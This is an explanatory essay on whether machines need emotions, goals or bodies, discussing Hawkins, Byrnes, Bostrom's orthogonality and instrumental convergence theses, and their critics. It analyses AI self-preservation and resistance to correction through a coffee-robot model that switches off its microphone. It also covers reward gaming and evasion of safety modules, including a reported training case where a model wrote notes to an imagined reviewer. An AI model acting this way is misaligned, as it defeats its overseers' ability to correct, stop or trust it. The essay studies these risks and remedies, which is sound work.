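# Emotion, Motivation and Sensing in Machine Intelligence: What a Machine Needs to Be Useful or Dangerous

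## The two questions and the terms they use

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much a machine must share with humans before it can think well, do useful work or cause serious harm. Some think it needs emotions, and others think it needs a body with senses. Each of these suggestions covers several ideas, and people on both sides often use one word for two or three of them.

Suppose a space agency sends a crew of construction robots to Mars ahead of any astronauts, to build a shelter and a power station. Nobody on Earth can steer the robots by hand, because a signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Which human traits would the robots need? Their batteries run down, so something in them has to detect a low charge and send them back to the charger. Engineers call this interoception, borrowing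 the word for sensing the state of one's own body. Whether it amounts to hunger depends on what hunger is. Fear might keep a robot away from a cliff edge, but so might a rule about steep slopes. Ambition would get the robots to start work, but perhaps a list of tasks would too. A sense of touch would help them with a stuck bolt.

Eyesight looks like the one trait no builder could do without, yet researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have shown a crew that managed without it. In their laboratory three robots put together a shelter about the size of a shed from hundreds of identical blocks, in a little over 100 hours of operation. One robot fetched the blocks, another set them in place, and the third climbed through the inside of the structure and bolted them together. The blocks form a regular grid, and because the robots aligned each step to that grid, fairly simple software could catch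 and correct errors with no camera at all. Open ground is a different matter. In December 2025 an AI model planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, and it worked from high-resolution images taken from orbit, in which it had to pick out boulder fields and sand ripples, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover.)

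The case raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether a machine needs human emotions to be useful or dangerous. The second is how a machine's input channels limit what it can learn. Input channels are the routes by which information reaches the machine, such as text, a camera, a microphone or a touch sensor.

### The parts of an emotion

Philosophers and scientists have not settled on a definition of emotion, but they agree much more closely on what a typical episode contains. For example, when a hiker sees a tiger step onto the path, she registers it as a danger. Psychologists call this appraisal, an evaluation of how an event bears on one's goals, where "goals" includes needs and values. Her heart speeds up, her blood pressure rises, she has an urge to run, and she feels dread. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* (Bonard, 2024)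 adds expressive behaviour, such as a change in face or voice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) also lists the fixing of attention on the threat.

On this view, an emotion is a coordinated response to something that matters to the system. In humans it includes appraisal, bodily change, an urge to act and usually a feeling, which here means only the conscious experience.

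Theorists disagree about which parts of an emotion are essential. One tradition says the feeling is essential. William James, its best-known modern member, held that fear is the awareness of one's own bodily changes, so people are afraid because they tremble, not the other way round. A second tradition says the evaluation is essential, and a third says the motivation to act is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds something right in all three and gives counterexamples to each. The choice matters for machines because a follower of James will deny emotion to anything without experiences, whatever it does, while someone who defines emotions as motivational states could in principle find one in a robot that backs away from a ledge.

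Appraisal is on the list because the same event can cause different emotions. A mouse in the kitchen frightens one person and angers another, and Bonard explains the difference by whether each person appraises the mouse as a threat or a nuisance. A reflex, such as the kick that follows a tap on the right spot of a healthy knee, involves no appraisal.

Even in people, the parts of an emotion don't always occur together. Bonard describes an experiment in which Öhman and Soares showed pictures for 20 or 30 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to guess above chance what they had seen. Those shown snakes or spiders still reported feeling more negative and more aroused than those shown flowers or mushrooms. The review *As soon as there was life, there was danger* cites studies in which hidden threats activated the amygdala, a brain structure involved in responses to danger, and changed the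 state of the body, but healthy participants reported no emotional feeling even when researchers pressed them. The results conflict on whether a feeling follows, but both indicate that the brain can evaluate a threat, and the body can respond, before the person is aware of it. Each part also has its own function. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* gives the example of a faster heart rate and faster breathing, which bring in more oxygen. That would help a runner whether or not she felt afraid.

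Engineers have built several of the parts separately.

- **Bodily change.** On 2 July 2016 the Curiosity rover on Mars put itself into safe mode. It stopped most activities apart from keeping itself in working order and following a set sequence for getting back in touch with Earth, reports Webster (2016), in *Curiosity rover enters precautionary safe mode*. A Mars orbiter has a similar mode, which JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes as the programmed precaution for conditions that call up no more specific response.
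- **Urge to act.** The robotic arm in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* carries a material that produces a voltage when one end heats up. Above a threshold the voltage starts a motor, and the arm makes a movement that its builders chose in advance. Below the threshold nothing happens.
- **Expression.** A robot skin from Hong Kong, the subject of City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), triggers protective movements under intense or persistent pressure without any central processing. In tests an arm covered with the skin recoiled, and a robotic face connected to it changed its expression with the force, according to TechSpot. The developers speak of "pain", by which they mean a pressure threshold.
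- **Appraisal.** A chess program scores a position by how well it serves the goal of winning. No pulse quickens when the score drops.

Feeling is not on the list because there is no agreed test for it. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, face the same difficulty with bees and flies. They set conscious experience aside for now and look for signs that distinguish an emotional state from a reflex, including a response that outlasts its trigger, grows with the trigger's strength, carries over to similar situations and engages the whole organism. The heat-sensitive arm fits these criteria poorly, since a single voltage triggers a fixed movement. Safe mode fits somewhat better because it lasts for days and involves the whole vehicle, though few people would say that Curiosity is frightened. Baciadonna and colleagues also warn that clever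 behaviour does not by itself imply emotion.

### Motivation, goals and reward

Motivation is whatever in a system ranks outcomes and moves it to act towards the higher-ranked ones. A goal is an outcome the system acts to bring about. Emotion and motivation overlap (fear, for example, moves people to run), but neither guarantees the other. Sadness often brings little urge to do anything, and many people file their tax returns on time without strong emotion.

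A thermostat has a goal in only a minimal sense. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and it switches the heating on whenever the room is colder than that. It doesn't compare plans and has no information about what the heating does. A chess program ranks positions and has a world model, which is an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from an action. Its world model is small and exact, consisting of the board and the rules, and the program uses it to work out where a move leads before making it. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* recommends predicting such a program's next move by asking which move is most likely to win, rather than by picturing a human opponent. The program's motivation is task-relevant, meaning that it covers what the job requires but not the wider set of human drives. For example, the program ranks wins above losses but doesn't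 rank meals, friends or reputation.

Reward is something else again: a number that scores how good an outcome was, which a learning system uses to adjust itself. In reinforcement learning a program, usually called the agent, acts in some environment, receives rewards and changes so that the actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is normally the total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

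r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps after the next one adds only about 0.35 to the total. The designer of a chess program might give a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to mark individual moves as good or bad. Over many games, the program can learn that giving up a knight now sometimes helps it win thirty moves later. Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that agents that learned this way have surpassed the best human players at chess and Go.

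The definition of "reward" requires only a number, not pleasure. Reward also differs from motivation. Engineers often compute rewards only during training. Afterward, the program keeps choosing actions by the ranking it learned, which may not match what the reward measured.

### Sensors, grounding and embodiment

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a signal. The thermostat's sensor, for example, produces a reading of 19. Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it stands for, in this case between the 19 and the warmth of the room. A working sensor does not guarantee the right grounding. If someone moves the thermostat's sensor onto a cold balcony, it still works, but its readings no longer track the room's temperature, and the heating runs all night.

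Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts. A warehouse robot, for example, can photograph a box, lift it and sense that it is heavier than it looked. Ma and Narayanan use the word more strictly, for physical presence only, so they don't count a character in a physics simulation as embodied. Other researchers do. Readers who compare arguments about embodiment need to check which definition each one uses, because a claim that is true under one definition can be false under the other.

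A chat assistant has no body in either sense, and in the simplest case its only input is text. Researchers disagree about whether its word "tiger" has any grounding. Supporters of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on a body's interaction with the world, say that symbols get their meaning from real interaction. Ma and Narayanan reply that a digital environment can also give symbols meaning if it has consistent rules and gives feedback on what the system does. A program that writes code, runs it and receives an error message has received feedback from something outside its own symbols.

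The assistant in this example is a large language model, a kind of neural network that its developers first train to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers. The developers cut a huge quantity of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.5 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

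The result is good at continuing documents but not yet much of an assistant. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. They show it examples of helpful conversations. They also have people compare pairs of answers, and they turn those preferences into a reward for reinforcement learning. In Ma and Narayanan's view, this feedback supplies the ordering into better and worse that prediction alone does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer models also generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and that some act as agents with limited human oversight. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on that report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

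The corresponding part of the warehouse robot is a policy, the learned rule by which a robot or agent turns what it observes into actions. The policy might take in a camera image and the angles of the robot's joints, then compute a small movement for each joint, many times a second. Engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every parcel placed on the right shelf. They can also train it by imitation, in which a person guides the robot through the task and a network learns to predict the person's next action, much as a language model predicts the next token. Some policies map images directly to movements, while others first use a world model to predict where each movement would lead. A robot can also work without a learned policy. For NASA's shelter-building robots, planning software assigned the tasks, and the system simulated the build before the robots started.

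### Why people run the notions together

In every animal we know, sensing, emotion and motivation occur together. When the hiker sees the tiger, her brain appraises it, her heart and legs respond, and she feels terrified, and all of this serves her need to stay alive. We know of no creature that plans well but has no needs, or that has needs but no senses. Ma and Narayanan accept that every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism, but deny that this means intelligence requires being one. Anyone who thinks it does must explain why the parts should stay together when engineers build them one at a time, while anyone who disagrees must show that the parts which remain still work without the others.

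*If Anyone Builds It* uses the term "mechanomorphism" for the opposite habit, which is to assume that an AI must be rigid, cold and unimaginative because it is a machine. This habit also assumes that separate traits go together, in this case that a system without human feeling cannot be flexible or strategic. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins separates the traits when he says that intelligent machines will lack human-like emotions and drives unless people deliberately add them. Chace quotes this remark in *A new theory of intelligence* and does not find it wholly reassuring. Language models do not fit either picture neatly, because they have no heartbeat or hormones but still pick up patterns of emotional behaviour from the human writing in their training data.

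## The argument that a thinking machine needs goals but not human emotions

Jeff Hawkins argues that machines will lack human-like drives unless people add them. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He holds that such a model has no goals of its own, and that human drives and emotions come from parts of the brain that do little of the thinking. He concludes that engineers can copy the part that thinks, leave out most of the rest, and add whatever motives a job requires. Critics dispute each of these claims, and the last is the hardest to defend.

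### The map and the tigers

Hawkins runs Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, a folded sheet of cells about 2.5 millimetres thick that wraps around the older parts of the human brain and makes up about 70 percent of the brain's volume. He credits it with nearly everything people call thinking, including vision, language and mathematics. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview about the book, he uses the example of a water bottle he has never picked up before to explain what he means by a model. He still expects the cap to turn in a certain direction and to make a small noise as the plastic comes apart. If it turned the other way, he would be surprised and correct his model.

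Hawkins compares the model to a map. A general can use a map to surround an enemy army, and a trader can use the same map to bring goods to market. The map may suit one purpose better than the other, but the wish to fight or trade comes from the person using it. Similarly, he argues, a person with an aggressive "old brain" (his term for everything outside the neocortex) uses the model to be aggressive more effectively, and a person with a benevolent one uses it to do good.

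No cell in the neocortex connects directly to a muscle, so the neocortex can act only by way of the older areas, and sometimes they override it. A person can choose to hold her breath, but once her body is short of oxygen the brain stem takes back control. Hawkins places emotions on the older side too. Neurons there release hormones and other chemicals into the body, and without them, he thinks, people would feel neither fear nor sadness. He illustrates the division of labour with an imaginary conversation about food:

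1. The old brain signals hunger.
2. The neocortex searches its model and finds two places nearby that had food in the past. One route follows a river. The other crosses an open field where tigers live.
3. The neocortex reports both routes without preferring either. In the model, the tigers are just another fact about the field.
4. The old brain associates tigers with danger. It releases chemicals that raise the heart rate and cause other bodily effects of fear. It may also release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, across wide areas of the neocortex. Their effect is to stop the plan under consideration.

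In the river example, the neocortex did the planning, but nothing in it made food good or tigers bad. On this account, the appraisal of the tiger happens outside the neocortex.

In Hawkins's view, a builder can choose which old-brain functions to give a machine. He would keep basic movements, safety features and goals. A drone that delivers emergency supplies, for example, should have built-in routines for stable flight and landing, so that its intelligent part can work out which areas need help most. Safety features would work like those of a car that brakes for an obstacle even if the driver does not. Goals are needed so that construction robots sent to Mars, for example, do their work instead of spending all day charging their batteries in the sun. Engineers could fix the goals in advance, as genes fix the desire to eat, or let the machine learn them, as people learn from their society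 what counts as a good life.

Jeff Hawkins would leave human-like emotions and the instincts for survival and procreation out of a thinking machine. He thinks they would be harder to build than intelligence, which he attributes to the neocortex. The neocortex consists of about 150,000 copies of one small circuit, the cortical column. The old brain, where he places emotions and instincts, contains dozens of organs, each with its own design.

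### Where the brain divides

Many neuroscientists would object to dividing the brain into old and new parts. The division resembles the "triune brain" theory, now widely dismissed by neuroscientists, which held that mammals added a thinking layer on top of a reptile's brain. The neocortex is closely related to the pallium, a region that other vertebrates have. It is well developed in birds and reptiles, including crocodiles, which Hawkins gives as an example of animals without a proper neocortex. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence once she held the number of neurons fixed. The cerebellum and thalamus, which Hawkins counts as old, are, like the neocortex, far larger in humans than in chimpanzees. Both contribute to human intelligence, as do the hippocampus and the basal ganglia.

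Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks Hawkins is broadly right but divides the brain in the wrong place. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides it into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem acquires its contents during the animal's life, much as a neural network starts with random numbers and adjusts them in training. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired, and it sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape the learning. Byrnes puts the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum in the learning subsystem, and the hypothalamus and brainstem in the steering subsystem. His division doesn't depend on which part evolved first, and he thinks very simple versions of the learning subsystem go back to the earliest vertebrates.

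This repair keeps goals separate from intelligence, but it moves some of the machinery of emotion to the learning side. Hawkins counts the amygdala among the organs that an engineer would have to recreate to give a machine human-like emotions, whereas Byrnes counts it among the parts that learn. Byrnes has proposed that it learns to decode activity in the neocortex and feeds the result into the calculation of reward. If he is right, an engineer who copies the learning side also copies some of the machinery that connects thoughts with their importance, but can still leave out the particular list of things that matter to a human being.

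Engineers do not have to follow the brain's layout when they build a machine. A traditional chess program, for example, keeps the rules of the game and the scoring of positions in separate pieces of code.

### Choosing what to think about

A model with no goals may also be a poor thinker. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins allows that a copy of the neocortex might do nothing useful until someone gave it a motive. A map is inert, he says, and somebody has to embed it in something that acts. Fridman suggests that a machine might also need a sense of its own mortality, because without that urgency it could get lazy. Hawkins replies that a copy of the neocortex would have no such desires on its own. He has already attributed the desire to live to evolution rather than intelligence, since even the hummingbird in his garden cares about its offspring. In his example of a smart car, engineers have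 to specify what matters in driving, and the car will not develop other goals on its own.

Byrnes suspects motivation has a role in thinking itself. Prediction alone can produce answers that come to mind at once, and he describes the language model GPT-3 as working this way. To solve a harder problem, a system has to break it down, try ideas and give up on dead ends. Byrnes thinks it learns these habits because they have led to reward. Accurate prediction can't teach them, because the prediction "I will now try a simpler case" comes true as soon as the system tries one, whether or not that helps.

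He holds this view tentatively, but later language models fit it fairly well. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a growing share of their improvement comes from post-training, where developers use reward. This doesn't require fear or jealousy, but it does suggest that a machine able to solve hard problems will rank its own lines of thought as well as outcomes in the world, so its motives will not be a single instruction added to a neutral model of the world.

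### The component that judges plans

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from intelligence, and his main reply starts from that point. In the tiger example, the neocortex proposes plans and the old brain accepts or rejects them. Byrnes calls whatever accepts or rejects plans the judge. Evolution supplied the judge in humans, but an engineer building a Mars robot has to supply one and decide what code it should contain.

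Byrnes supposes that the judge is a fairly simple program that people write by hand, because a second intelligent machine that understood what a Mars base is for would need its own motives to judge well. The engineer would then face the original problem again. But the simple program contains no information about what a lubricant is, which causes trouble as soon as the robot has to improvise.

Suppose the robot has to build a machine that makes oxygen. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and the lubricant has run out. The planning part generates ideas, such as draining oil from a spare motor or making grease from something in the stores. The robot can't make progress unless the judge favours ideas that might produce lubricant, but the judge's rule covers only the finished base.

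Byrnes's solution is to pass value backward from the goal to the steps. When the planning part imagines an oxygen machine that helps to complete the base, the judge records the activity pattern for "oxygen machine" as probably good. When the planning part then imagines a gear that makes the oxygen machine work, the judge records the gear pattern as good too, and likewise for the lubricant. The judge doesn't have to interpret any of the patterns. Byrnes believes the human brain has exactly this kind of mechanism.

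For example, if the finished base has a value of 1 and each step back multiplies the value by 0.9, like the γ in the formula for reward, then the oxygen machine gets 0.9, the gear 0.81 and the lubricant about 0.73. An idea that leads to lubricant now scores well, even though it isn't in the engineer's rule.

The engineer's rule may not capture what the engineer wanted, a problem AI safety researchers call outer misalignment. In Byrnes's example, a company puts an intelligent machine in charge of its business, and a shareholders' lawsuit forces the company to give the machine's judge a single rule that a higher share price is good and a lower one is bad. For a year or two the machine makes good business decisions. As it learns more, it works out how to break into the stock exchange's computers and set the price to infinity, which satisfies the rule better than running the company could.

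A judge that does not understand the world can contain only a simplified version of what people want. Byrnes warns that a machine pursuing this version may behave very differently from one pursuing what people actually want. On Mars, for example, a rule that counted sealed rooms would rank a thousand sealed cupboards above one usable shelter. Designers could choose a less crude rule, but it would still be a simplification.

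The judge's stored values may diverge from the rule even if the rule is perfect, a problem called inner misalignment. The robot's high value for lubricant made sense while the gear was stuck. If nothing lowers that value afterwards, the robot may keep collecting lubricant long after the oxygen machine is running, although the rule does not reward a full storeroom.

Byrnes takes a human example from a section of *A Thousand Brains* in which Hawkins describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins is in favour of thwarting it. By Hawkins's account, then, a planning system can work against the system that supplied its motives, and Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins does not expect the same trouble in machines.

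Hawkins's confidence comes from knowing the mechanism. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he compared an intelligent machine to a computer, which can't decide to add a new register (a small internal store) to its own processor, whatever software it runs. Fridman replied that engineers could understand how Twitter's early recommendation algorithm worked, but not what it would do to society once millions of people used it. Hawkins granted that people cannot foresee every use of a machine, but insisted that some changes are still impossible unless someone makes them. That is true of the processor, but it is less reassuring about what a learning system stores, because an engineer may know every line of the learning rule and still not know which values it will have produced after a year on Mars.

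The judge could be a neural network that learns to recognise good plans and has no motives of its own, rather than a rule written by hand. Byrnes accepts this possibility but does not know how anyone would train such a network. He wonders whether engineers would collect 5,000 examples of a machine that accepts correction and 5,000 of a machine that doesn't. Developers build roughly this sort of judge when they derive a reward from people's preferences between chatbot answers, which spares them from writing the goal as a formula. But the judge learns from the specific comparisons those people made, and it may misjudge a plan that resembles none of them.

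Safety features have the same problem. Suppose an engineer adds a simple module that blocks the robot's attempts to copy its own software. The robot may become much better at planning than the module is at detecting, and if copies would serve its goals, it has a reason to look for a way around the block. Byrnes would still include the module because it could prevent accidents while the robot is learning. But he expects it to keep working only if the robot's motives also favour keeping it, and those motives depend on the judge.

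### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the separation of goals from intelligence in its most general form, called the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal", where a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine could have no aim except to calculate the digits of pi.

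The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for complicated motives. An agent may count as having a motive only if the motive is properly connected to how it makes decisions, which takes some processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can be highly intelligent in this sense and still be unreasonable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent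 planner.

David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If so, a machine could learn everything there is to know about ethics without gaining any desire to behave well. Bostrom thinks Hume's view can support the orthogonality thesis, but that the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs.

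The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are easy to build. Bostrom adds in a note that even people who knew how to build a superintelligent machine might find it hard to give it a goal that respects human beings. He and Hawkins start from almost the same premise but emphasise opposite consequences. Hawkins concludes that intelligence on its own is harmless, and he thinks it improbable that a machine would pursue a harmful goal against orders. Bostrom concludes from the same separation of intelligence and goals that an intelligent machine won't necessarily have good goals. Their main disagreement is over whether builders can give a machine exactly the goals they intend.

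Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They deny that the orthogonality thesis supports the standard argument that AI could end humanity. As they reconstruct it, that argument combines the thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises can be true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, like the human kind but greater, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

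The orthogonality thesis and the claim that intelligent machines would be dangerous may not be able to rely on the same meaning of "intelligence". If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone who grew up caring only about paperclips could reconsider that goal, so a machine that far exceeds human abilities should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the danger is hard to explain. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they process nothing outside the game.

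To become a threat, such a program would have to take a wider view and recognise, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why its reasoning would stop there. It seems arbitrary to them that a vastly improved Go program could work out that a bribe would help it win, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

For a program that ranks plans by their chance of winning at Go, the distinction between the possibility of a bribe and the thought that some things matter more than Go is less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. The possibility of a bribe changes the program's estimate of its chances, and therefore its ranking of plans, whereas the other thought does not change that estimate. The program could represent the thought, and even predict how people would argue for it, without changing its ranking. Müller and Cannon allow that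 a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but they want an argument that this combination is possible, and philosophers in Kant's tradition deny that the two can be separated so easily.

People do revise their goals, but often because they have many at once and one conflicts with others that they care about more. A machine with only a few motives would have less to weigh against any one of them.

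The objection also challenges Hawkins's view. If general intelligence includes the ability to revise goals, a machine could end up with goals that nobody installed and that might not be good for people. Müller and Cannon see some arguments that might lead a superintelligent being to conclude that human extinction is ethically best, though they do not advocate that view. They also think highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and they say they could be wrong about the argument as a whole.

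### The motives one job needs

A planning machine does not appear to need the full set of human emotions. The search for lubricant, for example, does not require grief, jealousy or a pounding heart. Hawkins and Bostrom agree, for different reasons, that a machine with human-like drives would be harder to build than one without them. It is difficult to say which motives a job does need.

A human builder on Mars would not strip the power station for parts to finish the shelter, or paint over a crack to meet a deadline. Her employer doesn't have to spell out these limits, because she already cares about the crew, her reputation and her own survival. An engineer who leaves such concerns out of a robot has to supply the limits another way. A simple judge would need explicit rules and a learned one would need examples, and those rules or examples would have to cover situations that nobody on Earth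 had foreseen.

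## How a machine without emotions or a body could do harm

A construction robot could strip a power station for parts without feeling anger. Some researchers think a machine could also come to ignore orders or resist a shutdown with only a goal, a world model and the ability to plan. Critics reply that evolved animals behave this way, and that a machine would do so only if somebody built it to.

### Goals that help with almost anything

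An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps reach another goal, not for its own sake. Someone who wants to visit her sister in Lisbon needs money for the fare, and so does someone who wants to see the pyramids.

The idea that very different machines would share such goals goes back to Stephen Omohundro, whose two 2008 papers Bostrom calls pioneering. Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He points out that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

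Bostrom's version, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these intermediate goals is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if its designers placed no value on its survival.

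A machine may also try to keep its final goal unchanged. Suppose a program has the goal of calculating digits of pi, and someone plans to give it the goal of forecasting the weather instead. The program would calculate fewer digits after the change, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom thinks this reason can be more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running.

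He also describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals. To win others' trust, it might make keeping its agreements a final goal and let them check the change. It might also change its goals because it already has a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might drop part of a goal because storing it would use more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth.

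### The coffee robot in numbers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the argument in one line, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes in an essay for Human Progress: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning applies to changing a machine's orders, since a machine told to do something else won't fetch the coffee either.

Suppose a household robot has one goal, to deliver a cup of coffee. Its judge, the component that accepts or rejects plans, gives 100 points to a plan in which the coffee arrives and 0 to a plan in which it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that the owner will call out for tea instead. If the robot hears her, its goal will change and the coffee will never arrive. It can prevent this by switching off its microphone, which takes a moment and lowers the plan's score by 1 point.

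When the robot compares the two plans, it has not received a new order, so the judge still scores them by coffee. If the robot keeps listening, the expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it switches off the microphone, the score is 100 − 1 = 99, so it chooses to switch it off.

More generally, let V be the value of the coffee, p the chance of a new order and c the cost of ignoring it. Ignoring the owner scores higher whenever

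pV > c

With these numbers, any chance above 1% is enough. The formula has no term for fear or resentment, and the result would be the same if the owner were about to switch the robot off rather than ask for tea.

The result assumes that the robot foresees that a new order might come, that its goal is fixed on coffee, and that it places no value on obeying. The table gives the expected score of each plan when one of these assumptions changes.

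| What the judge scores | Keep listening | Switch off the microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, with a new order foreseen | 90 | 99 |
| Coffee, with no new order foreseen | 100 | 99 |
| Whichever drink the owner asked for last | 100 | 89 |
| Coffee, minus 50 points for ignoring a new order | 90 | 94 |
| Coffee, minus 95 points for ignoring a new order | 90 | 89.5 |

Without foresight, the robot has no reason to spend a point on the microphone. This protects the owner only while the robot's world model leaves out the connection between her voice and its future behaviour, and a better world model would include that connection.

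A robot whose goal is to fill the latest order would leave the microphone on, because switching it off risks delivering the wrong drink. A smaller problem remains, because the robot could obey every order and still interfere with which orders its owner gives. Suppose it always delivers coffee safely but spills tea one time in five. The chance of a tea order then lowers its expected score from 100 to 98. If hiding the tea tin deducts 1 point but ensures that she never asks for tea, the robot can raise its score to 99 by hiding it.

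Penalizing the robot for ignoring an order keeps it listening if the penalty exceeds V − c/p, which here is 90 points, nearly as much as the coffee is worth. If a later job is worth 1,000 points, the penalty has to exceed 990. If the designer leaves the penalty at 95, the robot will obey orders while fetching coffee but ignore them during a much more valuable job.

### Whether anyone would build such a robot

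Hawkins thinks a machine like this is improbable because it would have to accept one request and ignore all later ones, and its designers would have to go out of their way to give it such a motive.

In the example, the designer asked only for coffee, and the disobedience came from planning. Even on Hawkins's account of planning, a judge that scores plans by whether they produce coffee will accept the plan with the microphone off. Byrnes, who uses a version of this example against Hawkins, concludes that designers have to make a deliberate effort to prevent such motives, not to create them. Hawkins could fairly reply that a sensible designer would ask for coffee "unless I tell you otherwise". The dispute then returns to whether designers can reliably give a machine the goal they intend.

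Hawkins also thinks it improbable that a machine could gain the means to resist human efforts to stop it. To defeat all such efforts, it would have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport. Societies already avoid giving anyone that much power. For example, no single person or organisation controls the whole internet, and several people have to cooperate to launch a nuclear missile.

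This is a strong argument against assuming that a disobedient machine will cause a catastrophe. The owner of the coffee robot can still walk over and unplug it. But a machine needs that much control only if everyone is trying to stop it, and people will not try if they have not noticed what it is doing. It also does not need that much control to seriously harm one company or one person.

Boudry doubts that machines will have this kind of goal. He argues that every goal an animal has traces back to the survival of its genes, so natural selection gave animals goals that persist across situations and a tendency to resist anyone who interferes with them. A chess program, by contrast, does not resist being switched off one move before checkmate. People may expect machines to behave like animals because, until recently, animals were the only agents they knew. Boudry compares AI developers to breeders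 of domestic animals, who keep the friendly and obedient ones. He adds that developers should make every goal conditional, so that the system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions, and that any resistance to shutdown should set the system's reward to zero.

Animals evolved to value survival for its own sake. The coffee robot switches off its microphone even though it has no such value. The chess program does nothing to protect its power supply because its world model contains only the board, but an agent that reads its owner's email may well find a plan to replace the agent.

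Boudry's conditional goals work better. He recommends roughly the robot that fills the latest order, and that robot listens. His zero-reward rule also works in the example, even without a perfect detector. If the rule catches a fraction d of attempts to switch off the microphone, switching it off is worth 99 × (1 − d) points, which is less than the 90 points for listening once d is more than about 9%. The rule has to catch more attempts as new orders become more likely. If the chance of a new order is 90%, listening is worth only 10 points, and the rule has to catch about 90% of attempts.

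Both remedies assume that the system will learn the goal its developers wrote down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case where this failed. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The developers noticed and went back to an earlier version, but Anthropic also reports that by the spring they were producing new training tasks faster than their systems could check them.

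The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, that drive evolved in social animals, and a machine that never had to compete for survival would have no reason to want to take over. The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees, and jokingly cites women as a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without setting out to conquer.

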